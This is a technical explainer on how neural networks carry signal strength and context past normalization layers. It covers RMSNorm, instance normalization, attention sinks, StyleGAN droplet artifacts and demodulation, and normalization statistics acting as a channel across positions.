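# How trained networks carry information past normalization layers and other architectural constraints

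## What a normalization layer removes, and how one large value preserves it

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as an image or a passage of text into an output such as a label or a guess at the next word. Activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer for a particular input. The network's parameters are numbers learned in training that stay the same from one input to the next. Training usually works by gradient descent, in which a program measures the network's error on a few examples with a formula called the loss, calculates which way to change each parameter to lower the loss, moves each parameter a small step that way, and repeats this many times.

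Most modern networks contain normalization layers, which rescale a group of activations to a standard size using one or two statistics computed from that group. This makes training faster and steadier, but signals that differ only in strength become identical. Strength is sometimes useful for the task, and in several well-studied networks training has produced parameters that preserve it, usually by making one activation in the group very large. The arithmetic behind this is much the same in image generators and language models.

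### A limit in the architecture, not in the loss

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier with 14 times fewer training steps by normalizing its activations. Their early experiments failed because the gradient steps ignored the normalization. Suppose a layer adds a learned number b to its input and a separate procedure then subtracts the average. A gradient step that ignores the subtraction raises b, but the subtraction cancels the increase and the loss doesn't change. The next step raises b again, so b grows without end. Ioffe and Szegedy fixed this by making the normalization part of the network, so that the activations would have the desired distribution "for any parameter values" and the gradient would account for the normalization.

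A limit of this kind is a structural constraint, because the designer builds it into the architecture and no setting of the parameters switches it off. A penalty in the loss is weaker, because training settles on a compromise between the penalty and everything else in the loss. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, trained the image generator StyleGAN with a penalty that grew whenever equal steps in the network's internal code produced unequal changes in the picture. On faces, the penalty lowered the average measure of this unevenness from 158.0 to 122.5. On cars, the measure fell from 981.6 to 651.2, but the standard score for image quality, where lower is better, worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. Training can't make such a compromise with a structural constraint, since the parameters can change only what goes into the layer.

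The gradient runs through the mean and the spread as well as through the individual activations, so it accounts for how changing one activation would alter these statistics and, through them, every other activation in the group. This stops b from growing without bound, and it also lets gradient descent adjust the statistics with some precision when doing so lowers the loss.

### The layers and what each one pools

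In an image network, a layer slides a small filter over the picture and records the response at every position. The resulting grid of activations is a feature map, and a layer with many filters produces many maps, or channels. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, wrote the common normalization layers as one formula:

x̂ = (x − μ) / σ, where σ = √(average of (x − μ)² + ε)

Here μ is the average of x's group, σ is the group's standard deviation (its spread), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then applies a learned scale and shift, y = γx̂ + β, with the same γ and β for every input. The layers differ only in which values they group together.

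Batch normalization pools each channel over all positions and all images in a training batch. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics, and the layer becomes a plain linear function that erases nothing. In *Instance Normalization*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016) normalized each channel of each image separately and kept doing so after training. Their networks repainted photographs in the style of a given picture, and they wanted to discard each photograph's contrast because the contrast of the result was supposed to come from the style picture. They doubted that a network could easily learn to do this with ordinary layers, so they built it in. Wu and He's group normalization divides the channels of each image into groups, 32 by default, and pools the channels within each group.

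Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current ones are transformers, stacks of blocks that keep a running vector for each token. Every block reads this vector and adds its own output to it, and the running vector is known as the residual stream. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, computed the mean and spread over all the units of a layer for a single training example. In a transformer that means over the coordinates of a single token's vector, so the statistics do not mix one token with another. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that subtracting the mean contributed little, dropped it, and kept only a division:

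RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

RMSNorm performed about as well as layer normalization and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Most language models now use it. Multiplying x by any positive number multiplies RMS(x) by the same number, so the factor cancels when RMSNorm divides x by RMS(x).

Softmax belongs on the same list, although its purpose is different. In the attention part of a transformer block, each token computes a score z for every token it can look at, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

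wⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The block then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information each token can pass on. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that the weights must sum to one, so the model cannot lower them all together, even when no token is relevant. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) describes the same limit geometrically: the output always lies in the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. If the value vectors are all long and point roughly the same way, attention cannot return a small output.

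| Layer | One group consists of | What each group loses |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, in training | one channel, over all positions and all images of the batch | two numbers: mean and spread |
| Instance normalization | one channel of one image, over all positions | two numbers: mean and spread |
| Group normalization | several channels of one image, over all positions | two numbers: mean and spread |
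| Layer normalization | all channels and positions of one image, or all coordinates of one token | two numbers: mean and spread |
| RMSNorm | all coordinates of one token | one number: overall size |
| Softmax | one token's scores for all the tokens it can look at | one number: the level common to all the scores |

Normalization removes one or two numbers per group, which is very little for a token with 4,096 coordinates, but the total depends on how many groups there are. In a layer with 512 channels, layer normalization removes two numbers from each image, while instance normalization removes 1,024, including everything about how strong one channel was compared with another. Batch normalization removes the least from a single image, because an unusually strong image stays stronger than the others in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy chose it partly for that reason, warning that statistics from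 a single example change what a network can represent by "discarding the absolute scale of activations".

Layer normalization removes a token's mean and scale, and the mean seems to matter less. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe the layer as removing the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), scaling what remains to length one, and multiplying by √d, where d is the number of coordinates. They ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven language models and found that, on average, the vectors had almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1) before normalization, even in the two models that use RMSNorm and never subtract a mean. The vectors' lengths, however, grew from layer to layer and varied widely between tokens, and normalization cut that variation by a factor of 10 to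 100.

Length can also carry meaning. *Probing with Noise* (2022) measured how strongly the length of an embedding, a vector that represents a piece of text, correlated with the labels in several language tasks. On one task the correlation was −0.32 for ordinary (Euclidean) length, and normalizing the vectors by that length brought it to about zero. But the correlation with another measure of size, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, strengthened slightly, from −0.39 to −0.44. Normalization had removed the information carried by Euclidean length but not the information carried by this closely related measure.

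### Why the change must come before the layer

RMSNorm turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into (0.85, 1.13), so no later computation on that vector can determine which one was the input.

The learned scale γ and shift β do not restore what layer normalization removes. They can undo batch normalization, as Ioffe and Szegedy intended, because all examples share the same mean and standard deviation for each channel. If γ equals that standard deviation and β equals that mean, the layer returns its input. In layer normalization, each vector has its own mean and standard deviation, but γ and β are the same for every vector, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the removed information cannot be recovered. RMSNorm has the same limitation. Its outputs lie on a sphere of radius √n before the learned scale is applied and, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves, on an ellipsoid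 afterward, whose shape depends only on γ.

To use the size of a signal after normalization, a network must first convert it into something the layer preserves. RMSNorm preserves direction, meaning the ratios between coordinates, and instance normalization preserves the pattern within a feature map. A learned conversion of this kind is a bypass, which is any learned way of keeping or moving information that a structural constraint was meant to remove or block.

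### Keeping a size with a constant

The simplest conversion adds a coordinate that never changes. Give the two vectors a third coordinate of 10:

(3, 4, 10) becomes (0.46, 0.62, 1.55)

(6, 8, 10) becomes (0.73, 0.98, 1.22)

The outputs now differ, and the original size can be recovered from them. Dividing the length of the first two output coordinates by the third and multiplying by 10 gives 5 for the first vector and 10 for the second, which are the lengths of (3, 4) and (6, 8). RMSNorm still erases one number per vector, but no information is lost because the constant coordinate's value was known in advance. Keeping the size this way uses one of the vector's thousands of coordinates.

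The constant has to be comparable in size to the length it preserves. If the third coordinate had been 0.01, the two outputs would have differed only in the third decimal place of that coordinate, a difference later layers could hardly use. Layer normalization also removes the mean, but two constant coordinates with different values, such as 0 and 10, are enough to preserve both the mean and the spread. The gap between them after the layer determines the original spread, and the position of the coordinate that started at 0 then determines the original mean.

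Transformers get some of this for nothing. In the usual design, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out for the Llama family of models, a block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original:

new h = h + F(RMSNorm(h))

The original h keeps its size, but every block and the final prediction layer receive it only after normalization. If h is (3, 4) for one token and (6, 8) for another, F receives the same normalized input both times and returns the same output, say (1, 0). Adding that output to h gives (4, 4) and (7, 8), which point in different directions (45 degrees and about 49), so they remain different after the next normalization. The addition turns some of the difference in size into a difference in direction. A constant coordinate also does this, but cleanly and in a form that later layers can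 easily use.

### Setting a size with a spike

In the previous example, the large value was fixed and the other values varied. If the large value varies, it controls the size of the other values in its group after normalization.

Take one feature map with N positions. All the activations but one are ordinary, with a mean of zero and a spread of s. The remaining one is a spike of height S. The mean of the map is then about S/N, and the variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the mean, or roughly s² + S²/N − S²/N². With thousands of positions the last term is negligible, which leaves

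σ ≈ √(s² + S²/N)

Instance normalization divides every activation in the map by σ. A map of 64 by 64 has N = 4,096 positions. If s = 1 and the spike is S = 640, then S²/N = 409,600 / 4,096 = 100, σ is about 10, and the ordinary activations are a tenth of the size they would be without the spike. Doubling the spike to 1,280 raises σ to about 20 and halves the ordinary activations. The spike's normalized value only rises from 63.7 to 63.9, because no normalized value in a group of N can exceed √N, here 64.

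A spike noticeably shrinks the other values only when its height approaches √N times their ordinary spread. At S = 64 in this map, it shrinks them by only about 30%. Larger maps need taller spikes. With 1,024 positions on each side, a tenfold reduction takes a spike of roughly 10,000. Because a spike can only shrink the other values, making some images stronger than others in a given channel would require the learned scale γ to raise the whole channel for every image. Spikes of different heights would then bring each image down to the right level. With one spike per channel, the network can restore the relative strengths that instance normalization removed, but each spike leaves a blemish where it sits. Karras and colleagues traced the droplet-like blobs in StyleGAN's pictures to such spikes.

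They hypothesized that the generator was "intentionally sneaking signal strength information past instance normalization". "Sneaking" describes what happens to the information well, but "intentionally" should not be taken literally. Gradient descent moves parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, so if a somewhat taller spike gives somewhat better pictures, the parameters that produce it grow. This can happen without the network having an aim or representing a rule to break.

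In a token's vector the same arithmetic has a complication. The output of RMSNorm, before the learned scale, always has the same total length, so a spike in one coordinate shrinks the others only by taking up most of that length itself. To make the output smaller as a whole, the learned scale must then suppress the spike. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found exactly this pairing in language models: the coordinates with outliers had learned scales as low as 0.006, where the average was about 1. They also proved a bound. If the spike accounts for a share r of the vector's length, the largest learned scale is γ, and the scale on the spike's own coordinate is at most k times γ, then

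RMS of the output ≤ γ · √((1 − r²) + k²r²)

For r = 0.995 and k = 0.006, the bound is about 0.1γ. The spike accounts for most of the input's length but nearly disappears from the output, which is ten times smaller than it would be without the spike. Qiu and colleagues call this outlier-driven rescaling and treat softmax as another instance.

In attention, one high score has an effect much like that of one large value in a normalization layer. Suppose a token attends to ten others, each with a score of 0 and therefore a weight of 0.1. If an eleventh token is added with a score of 4.5, the sum in the denominator goes from 10 to about 100, since exp(4.5) is about 90, and the ten weights drop to about 0.01. If the eleventh token's value vector is close to zero, the attention output shrinks about tenfold, and raising the token's score by another 0.7 roughly halves the output again. The output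 is still a weighted average of the value vectors, so it stays inside their convex hull, which now has a corner near zero. Tokens that have this effect in language models are called attention sinks.

Because softmax exponentiates its inputs, a much smaller value can produce the same reduction there than in a feature map, where the value had to be 640 times the ordinary spread.

### Collapse

Make the large value larger still and the rest of the vector almost vanishes. With a first coordinate of 2,000,

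(2000, 3, 4) becomes (1.732, 0.003, 0.003)

(2000, −7, 2) becomes (1.732, −0.006, 0.002)

The last two coordinates of these vectors point in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.36 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The complete vectors have a similarity of 0.99999, so they are interchangeable for most purposes.

One large value can dominate a vector with thousands of coordinates, even if it isn't extremely large compared with the length of the rest of the vector. For example, a vector of 4,096 coordinates with values around 1 has a length of about 64. If two such vectors both have a value of 1,000 in the same coordinate, their cosine similarity after normalization is about 0.996, even if they have nothing else in common.

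Sun and colleagues describe how a few tokens in language models, often the first of a text, carry massive activations, which are extreme values in a handful of coordinates. These coordinates keep nearly the same ratios to one another from token to token, so RMSNorm turns all the affected tokens into nearly the same sparse vector. In Llama 2 7B, the similarities between these tokens came close to 1.0 once the extreme values had appeared. Because the vector is nearly the same whatever the text, Sun and colleagues regard it as, in effect, an extra parameter. It holds almost no information about the token, but the rest of the model can use it as a fixed reference.

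A large value can preserve information or wipe it out, depending on its size relative to the rest. A constant about the same size as the signal keeps the signal's strength readable, but one hundreds of times larger leaves the signal present though too faint to affect later layers.

### What one number can hold

The information is still formally present because, in exact arithmetic, the collapsed vectors remain different. Anyone who knew that the first coordinate had been 2,000 could recover the 3 and the 4 exactly by multiplying back. Exact arithmetic also sets no limit on how much a single number can store. Two numbers can be combined into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.37 and 0.52 become 0.3572, and the same method works for ten numbers or a thousand. A constraint that removes one number per group therefore does not limit how much information the remaining numbers can carry.

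Noise and rounding limit how much information a vector can carry. For a signal with added Gaussian noise, the standard formula from information theory gives ½ log₂(1 + P/M) bits per number, where P is the power of the signal and M the power of the noise. If the signal is 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, each number can carry 6.6 bits. Rounding loses more information when a vector has outliers. To save memory, engineers often store activations as 8-bit integers, and in the simplest scheme the largest value in the vector sets the spacing between levels. With a maximum of 2,000 and 127 levels on either side of zero, the levels are almost 16 apart, so the 3, the 4, the −7 and the 2 all round to zero. The two vectors above become identical, and no later layer can separate them. Qiu and colleagues name this as one of the main practical problems with outliers, which dominate the range of values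 that a low-precision format has to cover.

The small constant ε in the formulas also lets size pass through the layer, without any spike, when a group's spread is very small. Wu and He's code sets ε to 0.00001, so once the spread falls to around 0.003 or below, ε makes up much of the denominator and the output shrinks along with the input.

The training method also limits how a network can encode information. Alternating the digits of two numbers can in principle store both in one number, but a small change in either can make the combined number jump, and gradient descent needs changes it can follow in small steps. A spike works much better because each small increase in its height shrinks the rest of the group by a small, predictable amount, and the gradient indicates whether to increase it further.

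## Droplet artifacts in StyleGAN

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image is generated or a real photograph. Training alternately improves the discriminator's estimates and changes the generator to make them worse, so any feature that regularly distinguishes generated images from photographs should disappear over time.

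StyleGAN, which *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) introduced, starts each picture from the same small learned grid and enlarges it layer by layer, up to 1024×1024 pixels. A separate network turns the random numbers into an internal code, and this code controls every layer through adaptive instance normalization, or AdaIN:

AdaIN(xᵢ) = aᵢ · (xᵢ − μ(xᵢ)) / σ(xᵢ) + bᵢ

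The fraction is ordinary instance normalization of one feature map xᵢ, while aᵢ and bᵢ, the "style", come from the internal code. AdaIN was first used to give photographs the style of a painting. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017) gives the example of a channel that responds to a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes has a high average in that channel, and copying the average and variance of each channel to the photograph's features transfers the style. In StyleGAN, a user can take the code for some layers from one picture and the code for the rest from another. Each layer also adds random noise to its maps to produce variation that the code doesn't control.

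### A blob in nearly every picture

Most StyleGAN images contain a round blemish that looks like a drop of water. Karras and colleagues found it inside the generator even when it wasn't obvious in the finished image. It appeared in every feature map at a resolution of about 64×64 and grew stronger at each higher resolution. In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) compared individual pixels at 128×128 and found that values in the blemish were, on average, about ten times as large as those on the face or in the background.

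Karras and colleagues hypothesized that the blob was a spike that helped the generator restore the relative strengths of its feature maps, which AdaIN erases.

The style already supplies a scale aᵢ for every map of every image, so it is less obvious why the generator would need a spike for this. A plausible reason is that aᵢ is a simple linear function of the internal code alone, while the spike's height can depend on what the layers producing it have computed from the partly built picture.

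Karras and colleagues also found it puzzling that the blob survived training, because the discriminator should be able to detect such a consistent flaw. If their hypothesis is right, the blob probably survives because lowering the spike would make it fainter but put the rest of the picture at the wrong strength, which the discriminator would penalize more. The blob is also often much less visible in the final image than in the feature maps, which reduces the penalty for keeping it.

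### Pictures without a droplet

When Karras and colleagues removed the normalization step, the droplets disappeared. This shows that the droplets depend on normalization, but not that they do anything useful.

The rare images without a droplet, perhaps 0.1% of the total, are better evidence that the droplet has a use, because they are severely corrupted. Karras and colleagues traced one of them through the generator alongside a normal image. The two looked alike at 64×64. At 128×128, the droplet formed only in the normal image, and the other image's facial features came out of normalization too strong. Its signal overshot at 256×256, and several spurious droplets formed at higher resolutions. Karras and colleagues concluded that the generator "fully relies on" the droplet.

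The spike arithmetic predicts this failure when a map loses its spike. But Karras and colleagues observed the failures rather than causing them by deleting droplets, so an earlier fault could have caused both the missing droplet and the corruption. The later layers' reliance on droplets also doesn't show how the droplets began. If they first arose by accident, later layers would still have adapted to them and would fail without them.

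### Demodulation

Deleting the normalization was the easiest repair and slightly improved image quality. But a style can amplify some feature maps tenfold or more, and unless something counteracts this, later layers can't work properly when a user mixes styles. Karras and colleagues wanted to cancel the amplification without measuring the activations.

They first simplified the layer by moving the added noise and biases after the normalization. They found that the layer could then adjust only the spread, without changing the mean. Three operations remained: scaling the input maps by the style, mixing them with a convolution (the sliding filters), and normalizing the result. The new design folds all three into the filter weights and became part of StyleGAN2.

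1. Modulation. Multiplying input map i by a style scale sᵢ has the same effect as multiplying every weight that reads from that map, so w′ᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ · wᵢⱼₖ. Here j is the output map and k is the position within the filter.
2. Expected spread. If the inputs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, output map j has a standard deviation of σⱼ = √(sum of w′ᵢⱼₖ² over i and k).
3. Demodulation. Dividing the weights by this number brings the expected spread back to 1: w″ᵢⱼₖ = w′ᵢⱼₖ / √(sum of w′ᵢⱼₖ² over i and k, plus ε).

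Suppose an output map combines two input maps with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the style multiplies the first weight by 10. The modulated weights are 6 and 0.8, which give the output an expected spread of √36.64, or about 6.05. Dividing the weights by this spread gives final weights of 0.99 and 0.13. The style has made the first input dominate the mixture, but the output's expected spread is still 1.

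If a spike of 640 is added at one position of the first input, a 64×64 map, instance normalization would shrink the rest of the output about tenfold, because the spike raises the standard deviation. Demodulation multiplies the spike by 0.99 and leaves the output unchanged wherever the filter window doesn't include it. The divisor in demodulation depends only on the weights and the style, so training can't reduce the loss elsewhere in the map by making a spike taller.

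Demodulation also preserves signal strength, which instance normalization erases. If the inputs are twice as strong as usual, the output is too. The droplets disappeared under the new design, but the design had changed two things at once: a spike no longer affected the rest of the map, and the generator no longer needed one to convey strength.

Karras and colleagues compared the two generators on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces:

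| Generator | FID (lower is better) | Path length (lower is better) | Precision (higher is better) | Recall (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original StyleGAN | 4.40 | 212.1 | 0.721 | 0.399 |
| With demodulation | 4.39 | 175.4 | 0.702 | 0.425 |

FID uses the features of an image classifier to measure how much generated images, as a group, differ from real ones. Path length measures how abruptly the image changes as the internal code varies. Precision is the share of generated images that resemble the training data, and recall is the share of the training data that the generator can produce.

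FID barely changed, although the repair removed a visible flaw from nearly every picture. FID is poorly suited to detecting this flaw because, as Karras and colleagues note, the classifiers behind FID, precision and recall respond more to texture than to shape, and a small blob changes little of a picture's texture. They consider the shift from precision to recall desirable, because a standard adjustment after training can turn recall into precision but not the reverse. Path length improved most clearly, and it improved even more on pictures of cars, falling from 1484.5 to 862.4. The second row of the table includes the simplifications as well as demodulation, though Karras and colleagues found that the simplifications alone had a neutral or slightly positive effect.

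### An accident that normalization amplifies

Tan and colleagues explain the same blobs without assuming they serve a purpose. In their account, a layer with up to 512 feature maps and random noise at every pixel will probably contain a few unusually large values. These tend to be in the background, because training shapes the face much more closely. The large values then spread to other maps through successive layers, and instance normalization amplifies them.

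Their calculation starts with a map in which a share α of the pixels is far larger than the rest. After instance normalization, the average value of those pixels is about

√((1 − α) / α)

An early blob typically covers three or four pixels of a 32×32 map. For four pixels, α is 4/1,024 and the formula gives about 16. For a facial feature that fills a quarter of its map, it gives only about 1.7. The blob therefore outweighs the facial feature when the next convolution adds these maps together.

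Instance normalization amplifies the blob relative to features in other maps, because it gives higher peak values to features concentrated in a few pixels. It does not change how far the blob stands out from the rest of its own map, since it divides the whole map by one number.

This account explains several details that the signal-strength hypothesis does not. Tan and colleagues attribute the round shape to the 3×3 filters. A pixel in the middle of a blob has large values all around it, while one at the edge has only a few, so the blob fades outward. Most images have just one blob because a patch must be big enough to spread between maps but small enough for normalization to favour it.

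Running the generator several times with the same internal code but new noise moved the blob and hardly changed the face. In a generator without noise, switching off a single feature map at 8×8 was enough to move the blob, but did not remove it. Switching off single maps at 128×128 changed only the blob's colour or texture, which suggests that the early layers had already fixed its position.

Blobs still appeared when Tan and colleagues retrained StyleGAN without noise, which contradicts their conclusion that the noise triggers the artifacts and the learned generator does not. They undid StyleGAN's differences from its predecessor one at a time, retraining the generator after each change. Blobs also appeared after they removed the network that produces the internal code, or the style scaling and shifting. Noise can still affect where a blob forms.

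Only replacing instance normalization with pixel normalization eliminated the blobs. Pixel normalization divides the values at one position by their root mean square across all channels, as RMSNorm does for a token. A spike then shrinks only the other values at its own position. The pictures were worse overall, so Tan and colleagues used a learned mixture of the two normalizations for each channel. After training, early layers used mostly instance normalization and later layers used mostly pixel normalization. The blobs did not return, and picture quality improved.

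Liu, Wang and colleagues found similar water drops in another network that used AdaIN, as reported in *Separating Content and Style for Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2021). They kept the normalization but limited the style's scale and shift to the range from 0 to 1 to stop the activations becoming too large. This fits the amplification account fairly well, as does Tan and colleagues' observation that the 8×8 map whose removal moved the blob had an unusually large learned scale and shift.

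Both accounts attribute the droplets to instance normalization, and both could be partly right. The first spike could arise by accident, and training could then keep it because it helps. Amplification alone does not easily explain why images without a droplet are badly corrupted, or why training never found weights that damp the droplet even though the discriminator can detect it. The signal-strength hypothesis explains both facts, though it relies on a small number of failed images.

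Two experiments would help determine whether droplets exist to carry signal strength or are amplified accidents. In a trained generator, a researcher could erase the spike but keep dividing by the spread measured before the erasure. If the image stayed intact, but broke when the layer measured the spread again, the spike would matter only through its effect on the spread. That would show what the spike does in the trained generator, but not why it arose. The second experiment would train a new generator that keeps instance normalization but passes the measured spreads to the next layer as extra inputs. Droplets should then fade if they exist to carry signal strength, because that information has an easier route, but remain if they are accidents.

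### Large values after the repair

Demodulation assumes that its inputs have a standard deviation of 1. *Feature Proliferation* (Song, Liang and colleagues, 2023) checked this assumption on 10,000 StyleGAN2 images and found that it does not hold. A feature map with abnormally large values is still abnormally large after demodulation and dominates the sums in the next layer, so more maps become abnormal with each layer. This causes a different kind of artifact, which also affects the later StyleGAN3.

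Song and colleagues intervened directly on the feature maps, which the droplet studies did not do. Setting one abnormal map to zero in an early layer removed the artifact from the picture, and inserting that map into a good picture produced a similar artifact. They saw no significant spread of abnormal values in the original StyleGAN, because AdaIN rescales each map using its measured statistics. This limits abnormal values but lets a spike affect the scale of the rest of the map. Using expected statistics instead removes that effect but lets abnormal values through.

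### Blobs in diffusion models

A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Most large ones work on a compressed version of the picture, the latent, and a separately trained autoencoder converts between latents and pixels.

StyleGAN's droplets influenced how Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2023) redesigned a denoising network in *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models*, although they reported no blobs in that network. Its activations kept growing throughout training. Adding more group normalization made the images much worse, and they suggested that this might be related to StyleGAN, where too much normalization had led layers to bypass it. They instead divided each weight vector by its length, which, like demodulation, controls the expected size of the output without measuring the actual output, and FID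 fell from 6.96 to 3.75.

Karras, Aittala and colleagues later removed all the group normalization layers, and FID fell from 3.02 to 2.71. They kept a smaller number of pixel normalization layers, which gave a slight further benefit. They object to normalizing over a whole image because it makes every part of the picture affect every other part, whereas attention lets the network learn which parts should interact. The improvement is not evidence of hidden spikes, however. They suspected a simpler cause, at least in the second half of the network: the training loss depends on the absolute scale of the output, and normalization makes that scale harder to get right.

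Actual blobs have appeared mostly in the autoencoders. *Boosting Latent Diffusion with Perceptual Objectives* (2024) describes small patches in the deeper decoder layers whose values are orders of magnitude higher than those around them. Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues (2024), in *LiteVAE*, saw similar imbalances and blamed group normalization for destroying the relative strengths of features. They replaced it in the decoder with a form of demodulation whose scales are learned and fixed after training. The feature maps became more even, and the FID of reconstructed images improved slightly from 1.01 to 0.97.

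Meta's video generator had the same kind of flaw. *Movie Gen* (2024) traces bright spots in decoded videos to a few positions in the latent with very large values. It hypothesizes that the autoencoder had learned to store important information about the whole picture there, which is a different function from setting the strength of other signals. Meta's researchers removed the spots without changing the architecture by adding a penalty, with a weight of 100,000, for any position more than about three standard deviations from the mean.

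One repair instead used a normalization layer to remove the blob. In *VIVAT*, Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) first saw a droplet in the corner of their autoencoder's pictures and blamed how the filters handled image borders. After they changed that, the droplet appeared all over the picture. It disappeared when they used a normalization layer that also feeds in information specific to each position. The extra information may have made the spike unnecessary, but they did not test the normalization and the added information separately, so their result doesn't show which one mattered.

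According to *Measurement-Consistent Langevin Corrector for Stabilizing Latent Diffusion Inverse Problem Solvers* (2026), the latents of Stable Diffusion 1.5 contain outliers that its decoder can amplify into blobs, while those of the later SDXL contain none. But isolated peaks still occur in new systems. *Acting Through Registers* (2026) found peaks more than ten times the typical size in video diffusion transformers. An additional training loss suppressed them mainly in the last layer. They disappeared from the middle layers only when the researchers also gave the model registers, which are extra tokens that don't represent any part of the picture.

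## Normalization statistics as a channel between positions and between examples

A normalization layer can carry information from one place to another, because a spike in one corner of a feature map changes the normalized values everywhere else in the map. Distant positions can influence one another if the layer computes its statistics over a whole sequence, and unrelated examples can if it computes them over a training batch.

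### A network that finds its position in noise

An output's receptive field is the stretch of the original input that can affect that output. Stacking convolutional layers widens the field. With filters five positions wide, each layer adds two positions on either side, so 32 layers reach 64 positions in each direction.

Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Spooky Action at a Distance*, tested whether normalization lets information reach a position from farther away. They gave a network of this size sequences of 600 random numbers and trained it to output each position's place in the sequence, scaled linearly from −0.5 to 0.5. Because the numbers are random, the only information about position comes from the zeros that the layers add as padding at the two ends. Without normalization, this padding can't affect positions more than 64 steps from both ends. The network applies the same filters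 everywhere, so its average output must be the same at all such positions.

As this argument predicts, the network without normalization located positions near the ends and gave roughly zero, the average of all the targets, for the rest. The average output of a nearly identical network with instance normalization rose across the entire sequence. However, its individual outputs varied with the noise, and the criterion for success was lenient enough that it can detect information about position even when a single prediction is a poor guide. A position counted as located if its average output differed detectably from the average at every other position, over 3.2 million predictions.

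### How one statistic can inform a particular position

Pfrommer and colleagues propose that overlapping receptive fields allow the mean and spread to carry different information to different positions, even though both statistics are the same across a feature map. Suppose position 50 is close enough to the padding for its activation to reflect where it is, but position 110 is not. Both receptive fields include the noise from about position 46 to position 114. The network can shift the mean or the spread by an amount that depends on both the location of position 50 and this shared noise. Later layers can use the shift at position 110, where the same noise is available, but not at a position with different noise.

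Once the activation at position 110 reflects its location, later layers can repeat the process farther in. Reaching the middle of the sequence, 300 positions from either end, would take more than one step, because a single step could carry information at most 3 × 64 = 192 positions from an end, even if two receptive fields only needed to touch. Pfrommer and colleagues also trained small networks to recover position from each layer's activations. The region where this worked grew by a steady amount per layer without normalization, but with normalization it grew faster in deeper layers, where the receptive fields are larger.

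Pfrommer and colleagues also tested the role of the overlap. They ran two noise sequences of length 129 separately through the same network, and the only connection between them was a normalization layer that pooled their statistics. The network had to output −1 for the first sequence and 1 for the second. They copied the end of the first sequence onto the start of the second and varied the length of this overlap. With no overlap the task is impossible, because the sequences are independent noise and nothing distinguishes the first from the second. The error stayed at 1, the result of always answering 0, until the overlap reached about half the sequence, and then it fell to nearly zero.

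Two positions whose fields overlap by half are about 64 positions apart, so information probably travels much less far in a single step than it could if the fields only had to touch. Repeated steps could still carry it far enough. If each of the 32 layers carried information as far as its own field extends on one side, the total distance would be 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 1,056 positions.

The mechanism works only if the shared stretch is nearly unique within the sequence. A constant input has no such stretch, so normalization allows no communication of this kind. The mechanism works better with more statistics, and group normalization provides more as the number of groups increases, because each group has its own mean and spread. In networks with 64 channels, Pfrommer and colleagues could locate positions farther from the ends as they added groups.

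### Context from a single layer

Many tasks need only one fact about the whole sequence, and for these a single normalization layer is enough. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, calculated how much the normalized value z at position t changes when the input x at position s changes:

∂zₜ/∂xₛ = (γ/σ) · [δ − (1 + x̂ₜx̂ₛ)/N]

Here N is the number of values in the group, x̂ is an input after normalization, and δ is 1 if s and t are the same position and 0 otherwise. For a group of 8 channels and 4,096 positions, N is 32,768, so one distant input typically has about 0.00003 times the effect of the position's own input. But the effects of all the other inputs add up to exactly minus the effect of the position's own input, because adding the same constant to every input leaves the output unchanged. An experimenter who changed one position at a time could easily dismiss the channel as negligible.

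To measure the value of this channel, Tian trained networks to assign one of two labels to each of 4,096 positions from noisy evidence. In one setting, most sequences had the same label throughout. The best possible accuracy there is about 0.548 using evidence from nine positions and 0.976 using the whole sequence. A network with a nine-position receptive field and statistics pooled along the sequence reached 0.967. The pooled mean approximately encodes the share of positions with each label, which is nearly all the information needed when labels rarely change.

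The advantage shrinks as labels change more often. If the label switches n times per sequence on average, knowing the exact share of each label raises accuracy above chance by about 0.4/√n, which gives an accuracy of about 0.63 for ten switches. Tian derived this formula without fitting it to data, and it is accurate to within 4% when n is at least 3. The shares don't show the order of the labels, so a plain broadcast couldn't solve the localization task, which is why the overlapping fields matter there.

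The next experiment used simulated genomes, where the label for each stretch of DNA is the population it comes from. The third column of the table shows how much accuracy new networks gained when Tian widened their receptive field from 9 to 2,049 positions by adding layers. The last column shows how much accuracy trained networks lost when Tian deleted those layers.

| Normalization | Statistics pooled over | Gain from a wider field | Loss from deleting the added layers |
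|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 0.374 | 0.425 |
| At each position separately | channels | 0.374 | 0.437 |
| Batch, with fixed statistics at test time | batch and positions | 0.369 | 0.466 |
| Instance | positions | 0.042 | 0.417 |
| Group | channels and positions | 0.045 | 0.410 |

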